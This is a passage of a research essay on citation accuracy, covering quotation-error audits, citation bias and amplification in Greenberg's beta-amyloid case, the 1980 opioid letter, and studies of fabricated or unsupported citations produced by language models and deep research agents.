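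Their supplement, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, illustrates these grades. One article said that research "has consistently demonstrated" a link between feeling connected to one's community and having less depression and anxiety. In the cited study, community connectedness did not predict either once the researchers had controlled for support from family and friends, so the raters graded the claim inaccurate. They gave a less severe grade to a claim that joint replacement is a risk factor for chronic opioid use. It omitted that the source had found chronic use mainly among patients who were already taking opioids before the operation. A few claims had two parts but a source for only one, an everyday example of the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

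Citation errors also appear in the briefs that the American Psychological Association files to inform judges about research. According to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), Marcus and colleagues examined these briefs and found that 7 percent of the citations completely misrepresented the cited research and another 20 percent omitted key qualifiers.

The worst category is about the same size in all of these audits, at 8.0 percent in medicine, 7.2 in ecology, 9.5 in psychology and 7 in the court briefs. The milder categories vary much more, probably because the teams drew the line between a fair simplification and a distortion differently.

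Authors who traced the citations to a single paper have found much higher error rates. Stang published a critique of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. Hosseini and colleagues report that 94 of 100 randomly chosen articles citing the critique presented it as supporting the scale. Such cases are weak evidence about the average paper, since people tend to investigate how others cite them when they already suspect a problem. Baethge and Jergas excluded such studies for that reason.

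### Why authors get sources wrong

Researchers have proposed many causes but measured few of them. Baethge and Jergas, who also work as journal editors, mention time pressure, misreading, and revisions that change the text but not the references. In their 2015 paper, they add that authors may see what they want to see in a source, or add a reference to please a colleague, a reviewer or an editor. Some sources are easy to misread because their abstracts overstate the results.

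Small Pond Science's *How often are you cited correctly?* (2018) suggests that some authors remember a finding but attach it to the wrong paper, while others write down something they believe and then look for a reference to support it. The blog's example is a writer who makes a factual claim about ants and cites Hölldobler and Wilson, whose book sometimes doesn't contain the claim. Wallat and colleagues call the same practice in language models post-rationalisation.

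Readers can't easily tell which articles are likely to misquote their sources. Quotations in more prestigious journals are slightly more accurate, but Baethge and Jergas warn that the correlation is too weak to be useful. Most studies found no connection between accuracy and the length of the reference list. In psychology, Cobb and colleagues found no connection between accuracy and the number of authors or the first author's seniority.

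### Do authors read what they cite?

The best-known explanation is that authors copy references from other papers without reading the sources. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how common this is from misprints in citations. They looked at a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations in a large database. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to independently mistype a page number in the same way, so they inferred that most of the repeats came from copying.

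In their simplest estimate, they assumed that the first author to make each misprint had read the paper and that those who repeated it had not. That leaves 45 readers among the 196 citers who misprinted the reference, or 23 percent. To include citers who made no misprint, they assumed that people copy a correct reference as often as a misprinted one. Each misprint had about 3.4 copies (151 repeats divided by 45). If each reference taken from the original paper also led to 3.4 copies, then one citation in 4.4 came from the original, which is again 23 percent. After refining the model, they got between 17 and 22 percent and concluded that only about 20 percent of citers had read the paper.

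In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) repeated the analysis for twelve well-known physics papers. The estimated share of citers who had read the paper they cited ranged from 11 to 58 percent. Simulations that allowed for the small number of misprints put ten of the twelve papers between 10 and 31 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy 70 to 90 percent of their citations.

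This probably does not measure reading. In the first paper, a "reader" is anyone who took the reference from the original or another trusted source. But a physicist could read a paper carefully and still copy its page number from a colleague's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury answered that, before the internet, copying saved no effort for someone who had the paper at hand, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would have noticed the mistake. Their answer overlooks people who had read the paper years before. In 2011 they conceded that copying a reference doesn't strictly prove that someone hadn't read the paper, but held that not reading it remains the simplest explanation.

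Some of the misprints may have come from the database rather than the citing authors. In *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post with the same title as the paper, Stegmann (2002) looked up five articles that the database listed with the most common misprint, page 118 instead of 1181. Three of the five had printed the page number correctly, so the mistake was in the database, though five articles is a tiny sample. Excluding all 78 instances of that misprint leaves 44 different misprints among 118, which would raise the estimated share of citers who had read the paper to 37 percent. The estimate would rise further if the database had also introduced other repeated misprints. Another physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share of readers at 50 percent, according to *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a note from the US government's Office of Research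 Integrity.

So copying is common, at least for famous physics papers, and the share of authors who haven't read what they cite is unknown. An author who copies an accurate claim along with its reference will still be accurate without having read the source. The American Psychological Association tells authors in its manual to cite only works they have read, but 4gravitons' *Should You Read What You Cite?* (2026) argues that the need to read depends on the purpose of the citation. A physicist who cites a paper only to credit whoever had an idea first can often do so without reading it, and colleagues will soon point out the mistake if the credit is wrong.

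Copying a citation is riskier when it is supposed to back a claim, because any misreading is copied too and can spread through a whole literature. *Telephone Games*, a case study from psychology, traces how researchers came to use the Inverse Efficiency Score, a measure of performance in experiments. Most of them relied on what earlier users had written about the score without checking the original sources, and many credited it to the wrong papers.

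## How chains of citations make an unproven claim look established

When dozens of papers make the same claim and each cites a source, most of those sources may be other papers that repeat the claim, and only a few may report experiments. A reader who sees all these citations will probably assume that somebody has tested the claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one such claim through the medical literature and named the ways in which citation had made it look established.

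Inclusion body myositis is a disease that slowly weakens the muscles of older people. From the early 1990s, some researchers held that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched a database of medical papers for everything published in English on the idea up to October 2007 and found 242 papers. He copied out each statement of the claim with its references, then classified each reference as supportive, neutral or critical. The papers cited one another 675 times on this point.

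Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are routes from one paper to another along one or more citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 54 paths, because the 40 two-step routes through the review count as well as the 14 single citations. The 675 citations he studied formed about 220,000 paths, nearly all supportive.

The evidence for the claim was weak. Four papers supported it with data from patients' muscle, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None included a count of the affected fibres, and the laboratory's chemical tests could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein that the body makes it from.

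Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres. The other seven patients had five or fewer each, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that molecules related to beta amyloid also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so they were not specific to this one.

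### Citation bias

Greenberg defines citation bias as systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received 6 percent, or about two each.

The laboratory also neglected its own critical papers, so the bias was apparently against the results rather than the people who reported them. In one of these papers, its researchers found that invading immune cells produce beta amyloid in several muscle diseases. They never cited that paper again on the subject, although they cited other experimental papers about beta amyloid 104 times.

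Greenberg then tested how much difference the bias made. He ranked the papers by "authority", using a method like the one search engines use to find influential web pages. The top ten all endorsed the claim, and six of them had no data from patients' muscle. He then simulated a network in which every author who supported the claim also cited the critical papers available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

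### Amplification

Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold. One review article lay on 63 percent of all the paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent. Greenberg counts citing a review as amplification only when an author cites it for experimental results reported elsewhere, so citing a review is not in itself a distortion.

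The number of citation paths is a poor guide to how many people were misled. Paths multiply at every step, so an early review that later reviews cite will end up on a large share of them, and no reader follows 139,000 routes. It matters more that later authors relied on reviews that cited the four supportive papers and left out the critical results. Many of those authors may never have heard of the critical data.

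### Diversion, dead ends and transmutation

In the other distortions, the cited paper does not say what the citing author claims. One of these, citation diversion, means citing a paper but changing its meaning. One of the six critical papers found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited these results as confirming the claim. Greenberg allows that "confirm" is perhaps open to interpretation, but the results were at least exaggerated. Over the next ten years, these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

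A dead-end citation leads to a paper that does not address the claim it is cited for. Some authors held that beta amyloid appears in muscle before any other damage, which would make it a more plausible cause. Greenberg found this claim in 27 papers, which gave 37 citations for it. Nine of those citations led to papers that did not mention the timing.

In citation transmutation, a hypothesis comes to be cited as fact without any new experiment. One early paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Later papers cited it as establishing that the deposits come before the damage. Greenberg also found 17 citations that presented conference abstracts as full papers, a practice he calls back door invention.

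These habits also appear in grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found bias or invention in eight. One applicant justified a focus on beta amyloid by saying that its build-up is an early event, and cited two papers. The first paper offered this only as a hypothesis, and the second called it likely, citing the first.

### What checking each link would catch

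A reader who compared the citing sentences with the cited papers would find the diversions and dead ends. They would also find transmutation if they treated "may come first" and "comes first" as different claims. Software can do some of this checking. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a language model follows a chain of citations one step at a time, checks whether each step keeps the meaning of the previous one, and carries the results forward. In principle, this method could find the step where "may" disappeared.

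Checking each citation against its source would not catch citation bias or amplification. Suppose that ten articles cite a review for the claim that zelcorin halves the risk of stroke, and the review correctly cites the positive trial. In all eleven citations, the source supports the claim, but a reader who counts references will see far more support than one trial can give. And if nobody cites the adverse trial, there is no citation of it to check.

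To detect amplification, someone has to follow every citation chain to its end and count the separate data sets there. To detect bias, they have to search for relevant studies that the authors left out, which is again the problem of total evidence.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a claim passes through four citations, each paper relying on the one before. In medicine, an average of 16.9 percent of quotations are wrong in some way. If each link therefore has a 0.831 probability of preserving the claim, and an error at one link does not change the chance of an error at another, the probability that all four links preserve it is 0.831⁴, or about 0.48, so more than half of such chains would contain an error. Counting only major errors, which affect 8 percent of quotations, raises the probability of an intact chain to about 0.72.

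However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because careless citation probably clusters in certain topics and groups of authors. If half of all chains run through careful fields with no errors, and the other half through careless fields where 33.8 percent of links fail, the average error rate is still 16.9 percent. But every careful chain survives, along with about 19 percent of the careless ones, so 60 percent survive overall. Clustering therefore leaves more chains intact than the simple calculation suggests and concentrates the errors in the rest.

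Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, found some direct evidence that errors carry over. They used a trained model to score, from 1 to 5, how closely a citing sentence matches the most similar finding in the cited paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original.

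The papers that cited an intermediary scored slightly lower, by 0.06 points, and lower still when the intermediary had represented the original poorly. Chen and colleagues call this the telephone effect, after the children's game. They matched the papers only by year and field, so authors who cite intermediaries may differ in other ways. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a citation is wrong.

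Errors can also cancel out. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's method to the popular claims that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. A hedged figure such as "30–40%" became definite in 9 percent of the citation paths, and a definite figure became hedged in about 8 percent. Because the rates are so close, much of this looks like carelessness rather than an effort to persuade.

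### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

A short chain of citations can also distort a claim. In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction. The letter did not report doses, lengths of treatment, or what happened to the patients after they went home.

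*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 later citations of the 1980 letter. Other letters the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11. Citations increased considerably after 1995, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. Of the citing articles, 72.2 percent used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8 percent did not mention that the patients in the letter had been in hospital. CBS News quotes one article that described pain patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

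Not all of these were misquotations. "Addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics" is almost word for word the title of the letter, so a checker that accepted the title as part of the source would pass it. The serious error was applying the finding to people who take opioids at home for months for chronic pain, because the letter had no evidence about them. A careful reader could have caught this by comparing the citing sentence with the letter's five sentences.

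Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring the doctors who prescribed the drugs. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on patient care and see it more as a symbol of how drug companies and others exerted influence. Citation counts can't settle the matter because they don't measure what persuaded doctors to prescribe. The journal has since attached a note to the letter, warning that authors have cited it "heavily and uncritically".

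### Citing a critique as support

A published refutation may not break a chain of this kind. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined how later papers cited three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. The effect is named after a factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. The critics argued that the factory data showed little or no such effect, or that the term had become too vague to be useful.

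Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited the critiques. They judged that 468 affirmed the Hawthorne effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. In 404 cases, the article cited the critique as if it supported the effect.

| Critique | Articles read | Affirm the effect | Neutral | Reject it | Cite the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
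| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |

The last column uses a broad definition of support. Most of these authors mentioned the critique while explaining how they had avoided the Hawthorne effect in their own study, without saying that the critic had confirmed the effect. Letrud and Hernes counted this as implicit support. Some may have cited the critique only to define the term. Even so, a reader could not tell from the citation that the cited work disputes the effect.

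The number of rejections is low because a researcher convinced by the critique will usually stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect, and so has no reason to cite the critique. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that such researchers could even be the majority of readers. The published record would still fill up with articles by people who believe in the effect, and they may cite a critique as one more reference for it.

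### How typical is Greenberg's case?

Greenberg studied one claim, in his own specialty, and presumably chose it because he already doubted it. His verdicts also depend on how he read several hundred statements. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for only 17 percent of the papers, though these included every paper with primary data. Greenberg published the statements, so others can dispute his readings. The main result does not depend much on them, because someone would have to reclassify a large share of the data papers to turn the 94 to 6 split into a balanced one.

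Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. Monarch Initiative's *Inclusion Body Myositis*, an entry in a database of disease mechanisms, now lists the beta amyloid theory as overturned. Beta amyloid is not specific to this disease, since it also turns up in other long-standing muscle conditions. It is still unclear whether myositis patients have abnormal amounts of it. The positive results come almost entirely from the laboratory that proposed the theory, and a literature search in 2026 found no independent replication. The entry counts Greenberg's analysis among its reasons, so it only partly vindicates him.

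*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited the only study with a comparison group, which questioned the operation, just twice. Fourteen of the 51 cited a case report from a 1944 lecture that had no relevance to the practice and that a literature search would not have found. Treasure infers that authors passed the citation on from one to another. But he had publicly challenged the operation since 2007, so the objection about choosing one's own target applies to him too.

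The irrigation study covers a different field and many more documents, 3,693 in all. Puy and colleagues found that 60 to 80 percent of citation paths ended in documents that had no data or did not contain the figure. They then estimated from the available data that irrigation accounts for 18 to 50 percent of grain production and 45 to 90 percent of water withdrawals. Both popular figures fall inside these ranges, so a number can spread through citations that don't support it and still be roughly right.

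Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, looked at four early trials of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. One trial supported the diets and three did not. Of the 28 review articles that favoured the diets, 23 cited only the supportive trial. Across all 62 reviews, however, the supportive trial received 57 citations and the other three together received 64, because reviewers who were neutral or opposed cited the evidence more fully. Citation totals for a whole field can therefore look fairly balanced even when most articles on one side cite only the evidence that supports them.

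The best summary of citation bias in general is *Scientific citations favor positive results* (2017), in which Duyx, Urlings and colleagues pooled 52 studies. They found that papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. When authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was right, the ratio was 2.7. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021) compared six biomedical topics and found the bias in four.

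So citation bias is common, but Greenberg's case is extreme. Papers supporting the claim he studied received more than twenty times as many citations per paper as those critical of it. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis tested for biases across all disciplines and likewise found that they varied widely and were small overall, though highly cited studies tended to overestimate effects.

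The bias is better established than its cause. In research on whether the chemical bisphenol A harms human health, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited, whatever the citing authors had found themselves. That counts against the explanation that researchers cite work that agrees with their own results. In another study, the advantage of significant results disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the prestige of the journal. Gøtzsche (2021), in *Citation bias*, objects to such adjustments because a positive result may attract citations by getting the paper into a prestigious journal. Whatever the cause, a reader who follows the references will find positive results over-represented.

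Authors sometimes neglect favourable evidence too. Gøtzsche describes trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces the need for blood transfusions around surgery. The combined results had settled by the twelfth trial, but researchers kept enrolling patients in new trials, and typically cited only a fifth of the earlier ones. Only seven of 44 later reports cited the largest trial. In this case, poor citation made an established claim look unproven.

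## How often language models cite sources that do not support them

A language model can cite badly in three ways. The source may not exist, like the phantom paper on zelcorin. It may exist but not support the claim, like the dosing study. Or it may support the claim but be a poor authority, like an advertisement for the drug. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a list of links often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

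### Sources that do not exist

The largest count of invented sources comes from scientific papers, whose authors increasingly use language models to write and to find references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two academic databases, set aside references that did not look academic, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

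Some references matched no database record even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues took that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

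They consider this a lower bound, since a real title with the wrong authors counts as a match. But the method estimates a total without identifying which references are invented, and any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would also raise the estimate. The best evidence that language models caused the excess is that it is larger in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

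These rates are far below those in experiments where researchers asked a model for references. Zhao and colleagues list such experiments from 2023 to 2025, in which models invented 19.9 to 91.4 percent of the references. Published papers presumably have lower rates because most of their references never came from a model and because authors catch many of the invented ones. Later checks catch few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3 percent of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

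A separate audit led by Maxim Topaz found that the share of biomedical papers with a non-existent reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (described by Retraction Watch in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Faulty software can greatly inflate the count of invented references. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces made genuine identifiers look invented. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Eleven of them were in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found invented references thinly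 spread over many papers. A sample of 50 papers is too small to show which pattern is typical.

Nine of İlter's 13 references combined parts of real publications with invented authors and altered titles. Two of these nine included the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that looked up only the identifier would have confirmed them.

### Real sources that do not contain the claim

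AI search tools look for web pages before they answer, so most of their links go to real pages. To find out whether the pages support the answers, Seo and colleagues built a dataset called CiteTrace. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose communities where a good answer requires expertise and companies have an interest in the answer, such as medicine, personal finance and home improvement. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search.

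The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million pairs of a citing passage and a source. Seo and colleagues downloaded the cited pages where they could, removed unusable pairs, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, grade the remaining 761,495 on their five-level scale. The zelcorin examples in this table illustrate the levels.

| Verdict | What the source contains | Share of pairs | Source for "Zelcorin halves the risk of stroke" |
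|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim | 61.2% | The positive trial |
| Amplified | A weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% | The modest trial |
| Contradicted | The opposite conclusion | 1.1% | The adverse trial |
| Misattributed | Related material about something else | 6.1% | A trial in which another drug halved the risk |
| Fabricated | Nothing that makes the claim | 24.5% | The dosing study |

"Fabricated" here describes the claim, since the cited page is real. Seo and colleagues count only the bottom two levels as failures, so their headline figure is 30.6 percent. By that rule, citing the modest trial or even the adverse trial would not be a failure, because a reader who opened the source would find the claim in some form. Counting every verdict below "supported" raises the figure to 38.8 percent.

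To test GPT-4o mini as a judge, Seo and colleagues had three people grade 200 of the pairs. The model gave the same verdict as the majority in 90.5 percent of cases (kappa 0.86). That is good agreement, but the researchers had included extra examples of the rare middle levels, so the sample does not show how often the judge errs on an ordinary mix of pairs.

One of Seo and colleagues' examples suggests that the judge can be too strict. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, a standard it called "trivially narrow", and cited a page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The judge labelled the claim fabricated, and Seo and colleagues confirmed this after searching the page for phrases such as "99.4%" and finding none. But the page gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, which imply a death rate of 0.63 percent and so a survival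 rate of about 99.4 percent. Rashkin and colleagues accepted the same kind of inference for George Harrison's age. "Trivially narrow" is GPT-5's own opinion, but its main factual claim seems well supported. If the judge often treats calculations this way, models that reason from their sources will score worse than those that copy them.

How Seo and colleagues extracted claims may also have affected the ranking. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which could include a sentence the citation was not meant to cover. For Anthropic's models, they used a field called "cited_text". In the one Anthropic example they print in full, this text matches the cited page almost word for word. If the field often contains excerpts from the source, a high fidelity score is weak evidence of how well the source supports what the model wrote. Extraction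 can't explain all the differences, however, because the two Perplexity models had failure rates of 18.0 and 34.1 percent under the same procedure.

### Real support from poor authorities

For the third kind of failure, Seo and colleagues sorted each page by subject and type of publisher, then looked up its score from 1 to 5 in a grid. For medicine, a government page scores 5, while a personal blog or a forum scores 1. A forum scores 5 for programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow are often the best authority. They set the scores themselves and checked them against ratings from ten specialists in each subject, who largely agreed.

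They counted scores of 1 or 2 as failures. The failure rate was 27.1 percent overall, 38.3 percent for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1 percent for everything else. The grid is based only on the type of source, so a careful blog post by a cardiologist fails and an outdated government page passes.

The models that represented their sources most accurately tended to choose worse ones. The table shows one model from each provider.

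| Model | Claim not in source | Unsuitable source | Official sources | Blogs and social media | Responses with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
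| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |

GPT-5 took 41.8 percent of its citations from official institutions, while Claude Haiku took 31.8 percent from blogs and social media. Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off between choosing good sources and representing them accurately, but "trade-off" may be too strong a word. Models from the same provider had similar scores, so there are effectively only five independent cases, and most of the pattern comes from the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than Claude Haiku at choosing sources and much worse at representing them. Across individual citations, poor sourcing and misrepresentation occurred together about as often as chance would predict, so nothing suggests that citing a good source makes a model misrepresent it.

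Official documents may be harder to cite accurately than blog posts. A blog post often answers the user's question directly, so the model can repeat it, but a statistical table usually requires interpretation, which the model can get wrong and a strict judge can reject as unsupported.

Seo and colleagues attribute most of the difference in source quality to the providers' search systems. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the fidelity failures of its ordinary model, but almost the same share of unsuitable sources. More reasoning may help a model use its sources without changing which pages the search returns.

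### Missing pages and exposure to failures

Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3 percent of the unique web addresses, covering 63.2 percent of the citation pairs, because many sites blocked their software and it could not read PDFs. They argue that the true failure rates are higher than those they report, because forums and blogs, which are often unsuitable sources, were especially likely to block the software. But they note that the missing PDFs were mostly research papers and official documents. Leaving these out makes the share of unsuitable sources look higher, so it's unclear which way the missing pages bias the result. The effect on fidelity is even less clear, since nobody knows how accurately the models cited pages that the judge did not receive.

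Their abstract says that up to 96 percent of users encounter at least one misleading citation, while their introduction says up to 90 percent. The detailed results support 96 percent for the worst model, but they count responses rather than users. Depending on the model, 71.3 to 96.1 percent of responses had at least one citation that failed any of three measures. The third measure is whether the page's purpose suits the question (a sales page may not suit a request for facts), and it accounts for few failures. If we count only citations whose source did not contain the claim, the range is 35.6 to 91.8 percent.

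Long answers have more chances to fail because they contain more citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity failure rate of only 13.1 percent, but it averaged 12.7 checkable citations per response. If every response had that many and failures were independent, about 83 percent of its responses would contain at least one failure. The actual figure was lower, at 62.9 percent, because the number of citations varies and failures probably cluster in certain responses.

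### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations of models since this test, and GPT-5 was already more than seven months old at the time. No one has repeated CiteTrace on current models. More recently, in *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of a later OpenAI model, on 225 facts that had changed after its training, such as which club a footballer plays for. With live web search, 2.6 percent of Luna's graded answers cited a page that contradicted the answer.

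This figure is much lower than 30.6 percent, but the two measure different things. The nearest equivalent in CiteTrace is the "contradicted" level, at 1.1 percent of citation pairs. Walters and colleagues also asked for short factual answers, which leave less to get wrong, though they chose facts on which the model's memory would be out of date. They counted a failure only if a person confirmed it, so their figure probably includes fewer false alarms.

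They also found that some errors probably arose because the model answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. Luna did this in 53.6 percent of its live searches. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened nothing, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across seven model set-ups with the same search results, 6.4 percent of citations were contradicted when the model had opened no page, compared with 2.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened.

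A provider's choice of sources can also change quickly. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared two generations of ChatGPT and found that, among the pages each one found, the older was most likely to cite news articles and the newer was most likely to cite academic pages. Tests through a programming interface, which Seo and colleagues used, also may not reflect what ordinary users see. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that the same 1,140 prompts produced 15,942 citations in consumer products but 10,718 through the interfaces. Most of the difference came from one OpenAI model, which searched the web for only half of the questions.

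### Medical answers and long reports

In an earlier study of medical answers, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems using SourceCheckup, an automated check of whether the sources a model cites support its statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50 and 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. The first figure is higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response. These models are now obsolete, but the study showed that web access does not by itself solve the problem.

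Deep research agents are programs in which a language model runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but only 39 to 77 percent of the claims passed a check against the cited page.

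Their rules were strict. A verdict of "uncertain" counted as a failure, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from the rules.

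Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 76.8 percent of the checks, while its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 54.2 percent. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than GPT-5.2. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, accuracy fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material. If reports with more searches also had longer uncited passages, the rule about preceding sentences could explain part of the decline.

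*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when a user asked OpenAI's agent to revise a report, the new version had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations.

### How an invented claim gets a real link

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this process to the telephone game in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026).

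Suppose the searcher correctly reports that strokes fell by 15 percent in the modest trial and attaches a link. The researcher writes "zelcorin halves the risk of stroke" in the notes and keeps the link, and the orchestrator copies both into the report. The link leads to a real trial of the right drug, but the claim is wrong. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the trial or compare the notes with the searcher's summary, because the report matches the notes.

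Hirsch and colleagues therefore check each agent against its own inputs. For each sentence the agent writes, a language model looks for supporting passages in the input. If they don't fully support the sentence, it counts as a hallucination. If they do, the model checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent kept enough of those citations. The possible citation errors are relying on uncited material, giving no citation, and giving too few. On 50 sentences, this method gave the same verdict as human annotators 76 percent of the time, so the error rates it produces are approximate.

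In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, the researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8 percent of the sampled sentences. The searcher agent made mistakes in 62.0 percent when it summarised several pages together, but in only 3.8 percent when it extracted passages from one page. However, 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator agent, so at most 15.3 percent came from other agents. Many of the researcher's faulty sentences presumably never reached the reports.

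About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the notes contained support for the claim but the reader could not trace that support. Citation mistakes may be easier to fix. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. These changes added 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their citations supported.

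### Right answers with incomplete citations

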